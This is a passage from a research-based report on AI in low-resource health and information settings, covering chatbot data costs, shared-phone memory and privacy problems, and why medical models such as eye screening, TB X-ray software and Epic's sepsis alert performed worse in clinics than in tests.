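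Most of this difference comes from the design of web pages. The pages had about 21 times as many words as the answers (3,311 against 156). Images, code, advertisements and other material around the text account for the remaining factor of nearly 150. A plain-text version of the web would save much of the same data without any AI, though the teacher would still have to find the answer in a long page. Only 2.2% of the pages came from Sierra Leonean web addresses, and most of the education ministry's pages were documents formatted for printing.

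| Cost per thousand results | |
|---|---|
| Web pages, data only | $2.41 |
| Chatbot answers, early 2022 | $30.70 |
| Chatbot answers, 2023 | $2.38 |
| Chatbot answers, 2024 | $0.30 |

The chatbot figures include both data and computing, and a later version of the paper puts the saving at 98%. Nearly all the chatbot's cost is computing. If the service pays for that, the teacher pays only for data, as when loading a web page. At the study's price of $1.01 per gigabyte, the data for a thousand chatbot answers costs less than a tenth of a cent.

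Twenty-five teachers recruited online from around the world rated the quality of answers to 100 of the questions without knowing where each had come from. They found inaccurate information in 10% of the chatbot's answers and 31% of the web pages. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so a current model would probably do better. Web search might also do better in practice, because each rater saw one randomly chosen page from the top five results, while someone searching the web can choose among them. The raters were also free to look things up, which a teacher with little data may not be able to do, since checking a chatbot answer against one average web page uses as much data as about 3,100 more answers.

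## What changes when several people share one phone or account?

Each message to a WhatsApp chatbot comes with a phone number, which the service normally treats as one person, but in many homes several people share that number.

Women in South Asia own fewer phones and laptops than women elsewhere, and their families often expect them to share a phone and let relatives look through it. *Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women* (Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues, 2018) describes how women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh keep some privacy on such phones by locking the phone or particular apps, deleting content, using private modes, or avoiding the technology. Avoidance is the hardest of these for an evaluator to notice, because a woman who never opens a chatbot leaves no record of why.

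Smartphone penetration in India rose from about 13.5% in 2014 to 55.3% in 2025, according to figures cited in *I Just Press Allow*, by Popuri, Sanghi and colleagues. But such figures don't show who holds the phone. Trickle Up's *Are We Designing Digital Inclusion Around the Wrong Assumptions?* reports on 93 women in the Indian states of Odisha and Jharkhand who had taken part in the anti-poverty organisation's programme. In many of their households, several people shared one phone. Husbands took it to work, children used it for school or entertainment, and women often had to ask for it or wait until everyone else had finished. Some women took turns with a phone and sometimes forgot what they had learned when several days passed between turns.

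Sharing can take at least four forms, which cause different problems for a chatbot.

| Arrangement | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | One person uses another's phone and gives it back | The owner's history affects the borrower's answers, and the borrower's questions stay on the phone |
| Joint use | Two or more people ask together | The software merges their details into one person |
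| Monitoring | A relative reads the chats | The user leaves out details, deletes answers or stops asking |
| Use through an intermediary | Someone operates the phone on the user's behalf | The intermediary's wording and settings replace the user's |

About one in five of FarmerChat's recordings had more than one speaker, so joint use is not rare. Intermediaries are also common. Popuri and colleagues interviewed 50 new internet users in urban India, many of whom relied on relatives or shopkeepers to set up their phones and make privacy decisions. An intermediary who leaves a chatbot's memory on may be deciding for someone who doesn't know the feature exists.

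### How a chatbot's memory works

ChatGPT's memory is information that the software saves from earlier chats and gives to the model in later ones. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version launched in April 2024. It wrote notes during a chat and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. A year later, OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that draws on many past chats, and in 2026 it rebuilt the memory system around that process.

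The stored notes typically describe a single "user". If a grandmother asks about insulin, her daughter asks about pregnancy, and her grandson asks for help with an exam, all on the same account, the software could build a profile of one pregnant student with diabetes.

This assumption extends beyond memory. Standard chat formats put all human input under one "user" role, and training usually optimises the reply for that user (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*).

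Tests of memory also often assume that each account has one user. OpenAI checks whether ChatGPT carries useful facts forward, follows preferences, and keeps its information up to date. In one of its examples, a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones. If the vegetarian's meat-eating brother asks from the same account, vegetarian ideas are the wrong answer for him, but a test that identifies users only by account would mark them correct.

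Checking memories against conversations doesn't solve this problem either. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) found that 84% of the ChatGPT memories it studied were directly grounded in what the user had said. That is good evidence that the software seldom invents facts, but when a family shares an account, a memory can match the conversation and still describe the wrong person.

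### Three people on one account

Suppose three people send 50%, 30% and 20% of the messages on an account, and memories form in the same proportions. One of them now asks a question, with the same probabilities, and the software picks a memory at random. The chance that the memory belongs to someone else is

1 − Σp² = 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62

The memory the software picks is about another person 62% of the time. The figure is 50% for the heaviest user, 70% for the second and 80% for the lightest. A woman who gets the phone only after everyone else has finished is therefore the most likely to get an answer based on somebody else's life. If the software picks three memories independently, the chance that at least one is about another person rises to about 93%.

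This doesn't mean that 62% of answers would be wrong, because many memories are harmless and some, such as the name of the village, are true of everyone in the house. Software also tends to select memories that are relevant to the question. This works well when a farmer and a student share an account, because they ask about different things, but less well for a mother and daughter with different prescriptions, because the account holds memories about both people's medicines.

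### How often the answer fits the wrong person

Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of confusion most directly in *AFA*. They built an assistant that recognises voices and keeps a separate memory for each speaker. In 15 pairs, simulated users with different profiles took turns asking GPT-4o ten questions each, for a total of 300. In one version, all the questions went into a shared history. In the others, the software kept the histories separate and gave the model the profile of whoever was asking.

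The researchers measured how much each answer leaned towards each profile:

lift(y, p) = sim(y, p) − sim(y₀, p)

Here *y* is the model's answer, *p* is a profile, y₀ is a reference answer to the same question, and sim is a computed measure of similarity in meaning. The subtraction is needed because any answer about cooking will resemble a cook's profile, no matter who asked. An answer counts as correctly attributed if its lift is higher for the person who asked than for the other user, so guessing would score 50%.

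| Version | Answers attributed to the right person |
|---|---|
| Common history, no profiles | 35.7% |
| Separate histories, fixed profiles | 60.3% |
| Separate histories, profiles updated after each question | 61.3% |

In one conversation where two users shared a chat history, a rock fan asked about clothes and got advice about pastel hair colours because the other user had asked about dyeing hair for Easter.

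The shared history did worse than guessing, perhaps because the users strictly took turns, so the latest question in the history always came from the other person. In a real home, one person might ask five questions before handing over the phone, and most of the answers would follow that person's own messages.

It is also unclear how much of the 25-point improvement came from separating the histories, because the version with a common history also lacked profiles. When Al-Ratrout and colleagues started without a profile and built one from the conversation, the score reached only 41% after 20 turns. This suggests that much of the gain came from telling the model about the user in advance. A clinic could collect these details when it registers a patient, but a public chatbot usually can't.

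Even the best version gave answers that were closer to the wrong person's profile almost four times out of ten. The score doesn't measure how many of those answers were bad, because advice can resemble a neighbour's profile and still be right. A single detail about a drug allergy, taken from the wrong profile, can also make an answer dangerous without changing its overall similarity much.

The voice recognition worked on all 50 clips in its own test, but the clips came from five synthetic voices. A harder test would use sisters who sound alike, speaking into a cheap phone beside a road.

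### What a relative can find

Sharing a phone or account can also expose one person's conversations to another. A chatbot's correct answer about contraception can still harm a woman if her mother-in-law reads it. Researchers have examined memories that ChatGPT users donated to see how much there is to find in them.

Dash and colleagues analysed 2,050 memories from a group of 80 users, mostly in the United States and Europe. Only 4% of the memories followed an explicit request to remember something. OpenAI's stated policy was not to store sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked, but 35% of the participants had health information in memory. (GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on average, so these figures are approximate.)

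In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 memories from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT had saved 95.36% of the memories without an explicit request. The result from richer countries was similar, which suggests that the product worked this way everywhere. Both studies identified requests by looking for words such as "remember", so they may have missed requests phrased in other ways.

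Zaman and Hoque also report that 41.11% of the memories contained health disclosures, but this figure is probably too high. Of those disclosures, 62.26% were details such as age, sex or occupation. The language model that labelled the memories also scored their privacy risk, and it gave 81.69% of the memories the lowest score, meant for text with no personal health information or only general questions. The two results conflict, since at least 1,608 memories labelled as health disclosures must have received that score. A more cautious reading is that about 18% of the memories carried some health-privacy risk and 3.63% carried a high or extreme one. Those 3.63% include the kind of fact a family member might act on, such as treatment for addiction.

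The audit also assumed one person per account. The model was instructed to treat any symptom, drug or test result as the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise. If a son typed his mother's symptoms without saying whose they were, the audit would count them as his. Zaman and Hoque identify shared family devices as a hazard but did not measure how many of their participants used one. Participants also had to export their own data, so people who depend on an intermediary are probably underrepresented.

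Both studies cover the older list of saved notes. The current version has a summary page where users can read and correct what ChatGPT has gathered about them. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* adds that users can see which information shaped a particular answer. These controls are useful on a private phone, but on a shared one they also let a curious relative read the gathered information in one place. The relative could then ask the chatbot for more detail, as OpenAI suggests users do.

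### How people behave when others may be reading

In a two-week trial in Lahore, Pakistan, described in *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave a WhatsApp chatbot about menstrual health to 13 students at women's colleges. The students and the chatbot exchanged 403 messages. Six of the students shared a phone, four with their mother and two with a sister.

Of the six students who shared a phone, one archived the conversation, one deleted each message as soon as she read it, and one deleted the whole chat when the study ended. The other three kept everything because they shared the phone only with a female relative. But the three who hid or deleted their chats also shared with their mothers, so knowing who else uses a phone isn't enough to predict how much privacy someone wants. The students with their own phones did not delete or archive anything.

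Privacy also seems to affect what people ask. In group workshops before the trial, a separate set of students mostly discussed menstruation itself, while chatbot users also asked about pregnancy, urinary infections and polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder. A developer who collected test questions only from the workshops would have missed these subjects. The same could happen with questions collected only from people whose families read their chats.

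Shahnawaz and colleagues relied on WhatsApp's own deletion and archiving features and added no special protection for shared phones. The trial did not test whether a relative's questions affected a student's answers, or whether any relative found a chat.

*Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (2026) reports that people in Saudi Arabia bought shared ChatGPT subscriptions from strangers to save money, then found medical records and personal photographs in the shared chat history. Many parents there also shared an account with their children to monitor them.

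*Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 245 people who shared AI accounts in South Korea and interviewed 36. Three interviewees didn't know how many people used their account, and one counted ten. Some users left sensitive details out of their questions, edited their prompts or moved to a private account because they expected others to look at their chats. A house rule against reading other people's chats was hard to enforce, because checking whether someone had broken it could mean opening those same chats.

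This self-censorship means that the risk of exposure can also lead to wrong answers. In the Oxford trial, people left out symptoms because they didn't know which ones mattered. A user on a monitored phone may know that a missed period matters and still leave it out. A model that asks good follow-up questions can help users who don't know what to mention, but probably not those who are deliberately withholding it.

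Researchers have measured wrong attribution in simulations and documented exposure mainly through users' own reports. Some benchmarks test whether a model reveals one speaker's secret to another, and Chen and colleagues cite one that found more leakage in group conversations than in comparable one-to-one chats. But none of the studies here counts how often either problem occurs on shared phones in poor households.

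Researchers have paid little attention to homes where people share a phone or account. Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of assistants built for one user and recorded 118 risks that arose when other people became involved. Eight concerned shared accounts, conversations or customised assistants, and six concerned households, compared with 31 in companies and other organisations. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, so they can't show where harm is most common. Only 32 of the 118 risks (27.1%) had a response that someone had built or tested.

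### What the remedies cost

A service could keep a separate profile for each person so that it doesn't mix up its memories of them. It could identify people by voice, but then they would have to speak, and the students in Lahore preferred to type. One said she felt hesitant about speaking her problems aloud. Voice also uses more data, since a ten-second recording at 16 kilobits a second takes 20 kilobytes, about 25 times as much as the average chatbot answer in the Sierra Leone study. The service would also have to store each person's voiceprint and protect it like their other personal information.

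Users could instead choose a name or picture at the start of each chat. This is cheap and can work for people who read little, but it fails if someone forgets to switch. People can also still see each other's chats unless each profile has a lock, and a locked profile may cause an argument in a family that expects phones to be open. Separate user accounts on the phone protect chats better but take up storage that cheap phones often lack.

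Deleting messages is free, and people already know how to do it. But a woman who deletes an answer can't reread the dose, and asking again uses more data. Deleting a WhatsApp message from the phone also doesn't remove it from the chatbot operator's records. If the service still uses the old conversation, the deleted question could influence the answer given to the next person who writes from that number. Evaluators can check for this by deleting a chat and asking a related question as somebody else.

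Switching memory off by default prevents old chats from affecting new ones, but users then have to repeat their circumstances each time. AfriGPT's text-message service, which has no memory, shows how demanding that can be. Retyping 300 characters over a data connection costs almost nothing, but it is slow on a small screen, and people may leave something out each time. Old chats also stay visible in the history, so a service would need to let conversations expire as well.

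Some proposals protect users from the company but not from relatives who share the phone. Zaman and Hoque suggest a notice whenever the software saves a health detail, with a button to undo it. The notice would help an owner who is alone with the phone, but a relative looking at the screen would see it too. They also suggest running health models on the device. This keeps conversations off a company's servers, but a cheap phone can run only a small model, and the record stays on the device that the family shares.

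Turning memory off and letting chats expire seems the safer default for a health chatbot whose users often share phones, because a user can re-enter details the chatbot hasn't kept but can't undo what a relative has read. A farm-advice service could reasonably keep memory on, since the whole household usually depends on the same fields.

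## Why did medical models that passed their tests falter in clinics?

Medical models that read eye photographs or estimate a patient's risk from hospital records get their input from staff and equipment rather than from conversation, so the patient's spelling and language hardly matter. Clinics were using such models before chatbots became common, so researchers have had longer to compare their test results with their results in clinics.

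Tests of medical models mostly report *sensitivity*, the share of people with a disease whom the model flags, and *specificity*, the share of people without it whom the model clears.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them in Bangkok. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year but was reaching fewer than half.

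*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes nurses photographing patients' retinas and emailing the images to an ophthalmologist, often in batches covering several weeks. The answers typically came back one to two weeks later. Google's model could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested the model on 25,326 images from Thailand's screening programme. Its sensitivity for disease that needs a referral was 97%, compared with 74% for the nurses, technicians and doctors who normally graded the images. Its specificity was 96%, slightly below their 98%.

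The 97% is probably too high. A panel of retinal specialists supplied the correct answers, but it mostly reviewed images on which the model and the human grader disagreed. When the two agreed, the researchers usually assumed they were right. The panel checked a sample of these shared grades and rejected about 4%. Healthy eyes far outnumber diseased ones, so even a small error rate among eyes graded healthy lowers sensitivity substantially. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues estimated that a full review would have lowered the model's sensitivity to 86% and the human graders' to 61%.

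The researchers also left out 4,595 of the original 29,943 images, about 15%, because the model, the human grader or both could not grade them. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the results.

Beede and colleagues then made regular visits over eight months to 11 clinics in two provinces, where they observed nurses using the model and interviewed them. The model rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its designers had set it to reject any photograph below a certain quality, to avoid guessing, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

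*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) attributes the rejections to the model's training on high-quality laboratory images. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model had done well on photographs from Thai clinics the year before. Unlike that earlier test, the clinics could not leave out bad photographs.

A patient whose image the model rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated when the model rejected images that they believed showed healthy eyes, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs. The nurses may have been wrong about some images. In the 2019 test, specialists reviewed a sample of images whose quality the model and a human grader had rated differently, and sided with the model 71% of the time.

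Clinics also had to send the images to a distant server. At one clinic with a slow connection, where patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., staff could screen only ten people in the first two hours. Under the old system, results took weeks, but patients didn't have to wait for them at the clinic.

The model also had benefits. Some nurses hoped to use its results to convince doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one said. Another nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Beede described her as "unstoppable" with the tool. When the model found disease, the nurse could refer the patient immediately.

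*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the researchers then had eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, so that only patients who needed the trip had to make it. This removed much of the harm without changing the model.

### Later results from Thailand and India

The Thai programme later published good results. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a 2022 paper also led by Ruamviboonsuk, covers 7,651 patients at nine sites. The model detected sight-threatening disease with 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity, as Onyeze, Sartawi and Nayyer (2025) note in *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*. Regional specialists checked every image as a precaution.

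This study and the paper by Beede and colleagues probably describe overlapping work, rather than a failure and its later repair. The screening ran from December 2018 to March 2020, and Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside a study of the model's accuracy. A model can grade accurately during the same months that its rejections and delays are causing trouble.

The sites referred 31.5% of patients because of disease, images the model couldn't grade, or poor eyesight. At that rate, if Thailand met its 60% target, it would refer about 850,000 people a year, or nearly 570 for each ophthalmologist in the country. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on this kind of screening, says benefits such as better use of specialists' time are implied but unproven.

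The largest body of evidence now comes from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where Aravind Eye Hospitals has used Google's system on more than 600,000 people. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, took a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites, 38% of them rural, and had American ophthalmologists regrade the images. For the two most advanced stages of the disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The system wrongly rated the disease as moderate in four of these patients, but that was still enough for a referral. For a broader category that includes swelling at the centre of the retina, it failed to refer 3.7% of patients.

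These figures come from more than four years of routine use, so they show that the system works outside the laboratory. They may slightly overstate its performance, because Brant and colleagues kept only images on which all three graders reached a consensus, which probably removed some difficult cases. Several of the researchers also worked for Google or Aravind.

The system rejected 20.9% of the images, about the same share as in Thailand, while the ophthalmologists found only 13.1% impossible to grade. But staff handled rejected images differently. They took up to three photographs of each eye, used drops to widen the pupil if none of them worked, and referred anyone whose images still failed.

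A medical model can perform differently in a clinic than in its test because of the quality of the input, the mix of patients, the threshold for a positive result or the workflow around the model. A better test set could have revealed at least some of the problems with the first three, but it would have revealed very little about the workflow.

### Input quality

Suppose a model rejects 20% of images and has 90% sensitivity on the rest. Of 100 patients with the disease, 20 get no result, and the model detects the disease in 72 of the other 80. If nobody follows up the 20 patients without a result, the programme's sensitivity is 72%.

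If every rejected patient sees a specialist who makes no mistakes, the programme finds all 20 of them as well, and its sensitivity is 92%. In general, with *s* for the model's sensitivity, *r* for the share of sick patients whose images it rejects, and *f* for the share of those who get a proper follow-up,

programme sensitivity = *s*(1 − *r*) + *rf*

A benchmark that leaves out bad images reports only *s*.

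The same calculation with the Indian figures gives a range from about 77%, if none of the patients with rejected images are seen, to about 98%, if all of them are. This assumes that sick patients' images fail as often as everyone else's. For people over 60, whose images failed 32.5% of the time, the lower end would be about 65%. As Brant and colleagues report, the system referred every patient with advanced disease, but a referral doesn't protect patients who can't act on it.

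Studies of AI eye screening count ungradable images differently. This is partly why Onyeze and colleagues could not pool the results of the six studies from low- and middle-income countries that met their criteria. Two systems with the same published sensitivity could therefore leave very different numbers of patients without a result.

A poor image can also get past the quality check and receive the wrong grade. In India, field workers often photograph people's eyes at camps with handheld cameras and without widening the pupils. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a system developed on images of widened pupils under these conditions, and the system detected only 62.7% of the disease that needed a referral. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* trained a system on 16,247 eyes that field workers had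 photographed this way at 20 sites. That system's sensitivity was 93.9% and its specificity 96.0%. The systems differed in other ways, and the second was tested only on images from the same project, but the results suggest that much of the lost sensitivity comes from unfamiliar photographs and that developers can recover it.

The preparation of a microscope slide matters as much as the camera. Screening for cervical cancer involves looking for abnormal cells on a stained slide, and software can do part of this. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* (Sultana, Condorovici and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system whose maker claimed a specificity of at least 63.5%, but which had a specificity of 12% in an independent test. Out of 100 healthy women, the system would flag 88 instead of at most 37, so a laboratory that bought it to save work would still have to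 read nearly every slide.

The review attributes the fall partly to differences in slide preparation, staining and scanners. It also cites a result that isolates the effect of preparation more clearly. Models trained on slides from one commercial process scored over 90% on other slides made the same way, but as little as 60% on slides from a rival process, even after the researchers tried to adapt the models.

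A hospital buying a model often can't check in advance whether its slides resemble the ones in the test, because the dataset's description may omit how those slides were prepared and scanned. Sultana and colleagues examined the descriptions of 28 cervical-cell datasets and found that 16 omitted how the scanner had focused on the cells. Only two described the staining in enough detail.

Ultrasound depends even more on the operator, who has to move a probe across the patient's body. AI can help by estimating the age of a pregnancy from a "blind sweep", in which the operator follows a fixed path without having to find any part of the fetus. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* (Kumari and Meena, 2026) reports a pilot of a smartphone-based device in Tonkolili District, Sierra Leone. Of the 2,315 sweeps made by 81 health workers at seven facilities, 83.8%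 were good enough for a model or a remote expert to interpret, and about 375 were not.

That is a respectable share for staff who are not ultrasound specialists. More skilled workers made better sweeps, and tutorial videos were also associated with better quality. In Guizhou, China, 34 hospitals introduced software that checks the quality of ultrasound images. Over 36 months, the share of first-trimester examinations that met the full standard rose from 39.5% to 82.1%. Nobody has yet shown that this improved the health of mothers or babies.

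Kumari and Meena also describe a model that transferred well. With sweeps by novices, its estimates of the pregnancy's age were off by an average of 4.1 days in Chicago and 4.3 days in Nairobi, about as accurate as an expert's. The developers had first made a small adjustment to the model for the new setting. Even a device this accurate on good sweeps could leave one woman in six without an estimate if the sweeps were like those in Sierra Leone and the operator had no time to try again.

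A test set can reveal nearly all of these problems if it contains images taken by the clinics' own staff on their own equipment, including the failed images. In the Thai case, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues had already reported thousands of ungradable images, but their sensitivity figure excluded them.

### Patient mix

A test set often contains a higher proportion of sick people than a clinic sees, because researchers need enough cases to measure sensitivity. A positive result is then less likely to be correct in the clinic, even if the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both places. The table shows results for 1,000 patients and a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

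| | Disease in 20% of patients | Disease in 2% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 180 | 18 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| False positive results | 80 | 98 |
| Share of positives that are correct | 180 / 260 = 69% | 18 / 116 = 16% |

In the second clinic, 98 of the 116 people the model flags would visit a specialist unnecessarily. A nurse there might reasonably conclude that the model is bad and start to ignore it, even though its sensitivity and specificity match what its maker promised.

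The share of positives that are correct is called the *positive predictive value*. If *p* is the prevalence (the share of patients with the disease), *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, it is

PPV = *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

Prevalence can vary widely within one country. In the 2019 Thai test, the share of images showing disease that needed a referral ranged from 6% in one health region to 32% in another. If the model had its overall sensitivity and specificity in both, about 58% of its positive results would be correct in the first region and 91% in the second. In Tamil Nadu, 3.7% of the gradable images showed one of the two most advanced stages, and 50.7% of the system's positive results for those stages were correct. Some of the patients with incorrect positive results probably had milder disease that still needed a referral.

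An evaluator can correct for this by reweighting, as with the complete and partial messages earlier. The only local figure they need is the prevalence.

The correction assumes that sick patients in the new clinic are as easy to recognise as those in the test. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* (Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2020) examined two rounds of screening in Thailand over two years. Sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 95.0% in the first round and 90.1% in the second. Some of the difference could be chance, but one possible reason is that the first round sent the most obvious cases for treatment, leaving more borderline ones for the second. If so, a model's measured sensitivity will fall each year in a programme that works well, and an evaluator would need to record how severe each case was as well as whether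 the disease was present.

### Thresholds

Most of these models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more sick people but also sends more healthy people for further tests. In the Thai test, out of 398 images with the most advanced stage of retinopathy, the model would have missed 18 if it referred everyone with moderate disease or worse, and 112 if it referred only patients it placed in the most advanced stage. A country with very few specialists might choose the stricter rule, and would then miss 28% of the patients who most need a specialist.

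Since 2021, World Health Organization recommendations have allowed tuberculosis screening programmes to use software instead of a human reader to interpret chest X-rays of people aged 15 or over. The software typically gives each X-ray a score, and people who score above a threshold have their sputum tested in a laboratory. Each programme has to choose a threshold, because the right one varies from place to place. Scars from an earlier infection can look like active disease, so a threshold that works where few people have had tuberculosis may flag far too many healthy people where many have. In *Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting*, Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) tested five products on nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and found that they did worse with older people and those who had had the disease before.

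To set a threshold, a programme can X-ray a sample of local people, give all of them the laboratory test regardless of their score, and calculate the sensitivity and specificity at each possible threshold. Testing only those with high scores would hide the cases the software missed. The programme must then consider how many laboratory tests it can afford.

Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 20 have tuberculosis. At a threshold of 60, the software has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it finds 16 cases and requires 114 laboratory tests. At a threshold of 40, it has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, so it finds 19 cases but requires 313 tests. Finding the three extra cases requires 199 more tests, which might be well worth it in a city hospital but impossible in a district with supplies for 150 tests.

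*Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis in rural South Africa* (Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey in which researchers set a low threshold of 25 after a pilot, to find as many cases as possible. Of 9,914 people screened, 99 had laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, and most of them had no symptoms. When the researchers tried the next version of the same software on the X-rays, it had better specificity at a similar sensitivity. So a new version can also require a new threshold, even if the patients and the X-ray machine stay the same.

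The eye-screening system has a second threshold, for image quality. Brant and colleagues explain that its developers set this threshold high to protect grading accuracy, and that a hospital could in principle change it. A lower threshold would reject fewer images but probably produce more wrong grades. A hospital whose patients can easily come back has good reason to keep the threshold high, while one whose patients travel for a day might prefer to lower it.

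A local test set can reveal a badly placed threshold, since trying another one on the same scores takes almost no work. Choosing the best threshold also requires knowing how bad a missed case and an unnecessary test each are for the people there, which the test set doesn't show.

### Workflow and a sepsis alarm in American hospitals

A model's assumptions can fail in rich hospitals too. Epic, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, supplied a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it despite little independent evidence about its accuracy.

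*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's *area under the curve* was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

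At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alarm in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the alarms were for patients who had sepsis, and doctors had already recognised it in many of these patients. Only 183 of the patients the model flagged, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly.

The hospital had electronic records, laboratories and plenty of specialists, so shortages like those in the Thai clinics don't explain this. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the model's predictions depended partly on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests and start treatment, and these enter the patient's record. The area under the curve was 0.87 when the researchers counted scores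 from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to about 0.5 when they counted only scores from before the doctors had acted.

A model like this looks excellent in a test on old records and is of little use at the bedside, where the staff already know what they suspect. A better test on the same records could have revealed that, because the records show when each order was made. It would also suggest that the model could do worse still in a hospital where overworked doctors order fewer tests, since there would be fewer clues to read. (Epic has since revised the model, so these figures apply to the version that the hospital was using.)

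The burden of the alarms is harder to see in records, because how many false alarms a nurse will tolerate before ignoring the next one depends on the nurse, the ward and the night. Similarly, no collection of retinal images contains the slow upload, the queue since 6 a.m. or the cost of a second journey. *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* (Zhou and Gattinger, 2024) reviews the lessons that Google drew after its eye-screening system had reached 200,000 people. These include dirty lenses, poor light and inexperienced operators, and a good test set could include photographs affected by all three. But the lessons also include changes in how clinics work that both staff and patients have to adjust to.

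A clinic can measure some of this before a model affects anyone's care. It can run the software in the background for a few weeks, without showing staff the results, and record how long each upload takes and how many images the software rejects. That would have exposed the slow connections and the rejection rate in Thailand, but not how nurses respond to a rejection they disagree with or whether patients go to the appointment. A trial in Rwanda later measured attendance. To learn these things, someone has to let staff use the model and watch what they do, as Beede and colleagues did.

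## Does advice from a language model improve care in understaffed clinics?

Researchers in Kenya and Nigeria have let frontline health workers use language models with real patients. In each of the three main studies, the health worker typed notes about the patient and a model commented on them. The results depended on how the researchers measured care. Doctors who read the records found fewer errors when workers had the model's advice. Researchers who phoned the patients afterwards found no clear difference in how many had recovered. Doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement in care.

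### Errors in the records in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and a year of supervised practice. When an officer finishes filling in an important part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis, Penda's AI Consult tool sends the record to GPT-4o, which returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow shows a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer has to acknowledge, although they can still leave the plan unchanged.

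*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The panel found that clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in the choice of tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The published figures imply that about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it had a treatment error.

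Someone who reads only the record can mistake better notes for better care. The tool prompts officers to fill in missing details, and the largest improvement was in history-taking. An officer who had already asked about allergies, but wrote down the answer only after a red alert, would have improved the record without changing the care. Better notes can't explain all of the improvement, though, because the panel also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions, which is a change in the care patients received.

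The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. For treatment errors, their agreement was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The result still counts as evidence, because random disagreement tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. But the 57% figure would probably change with a different panel.

Penda also called patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

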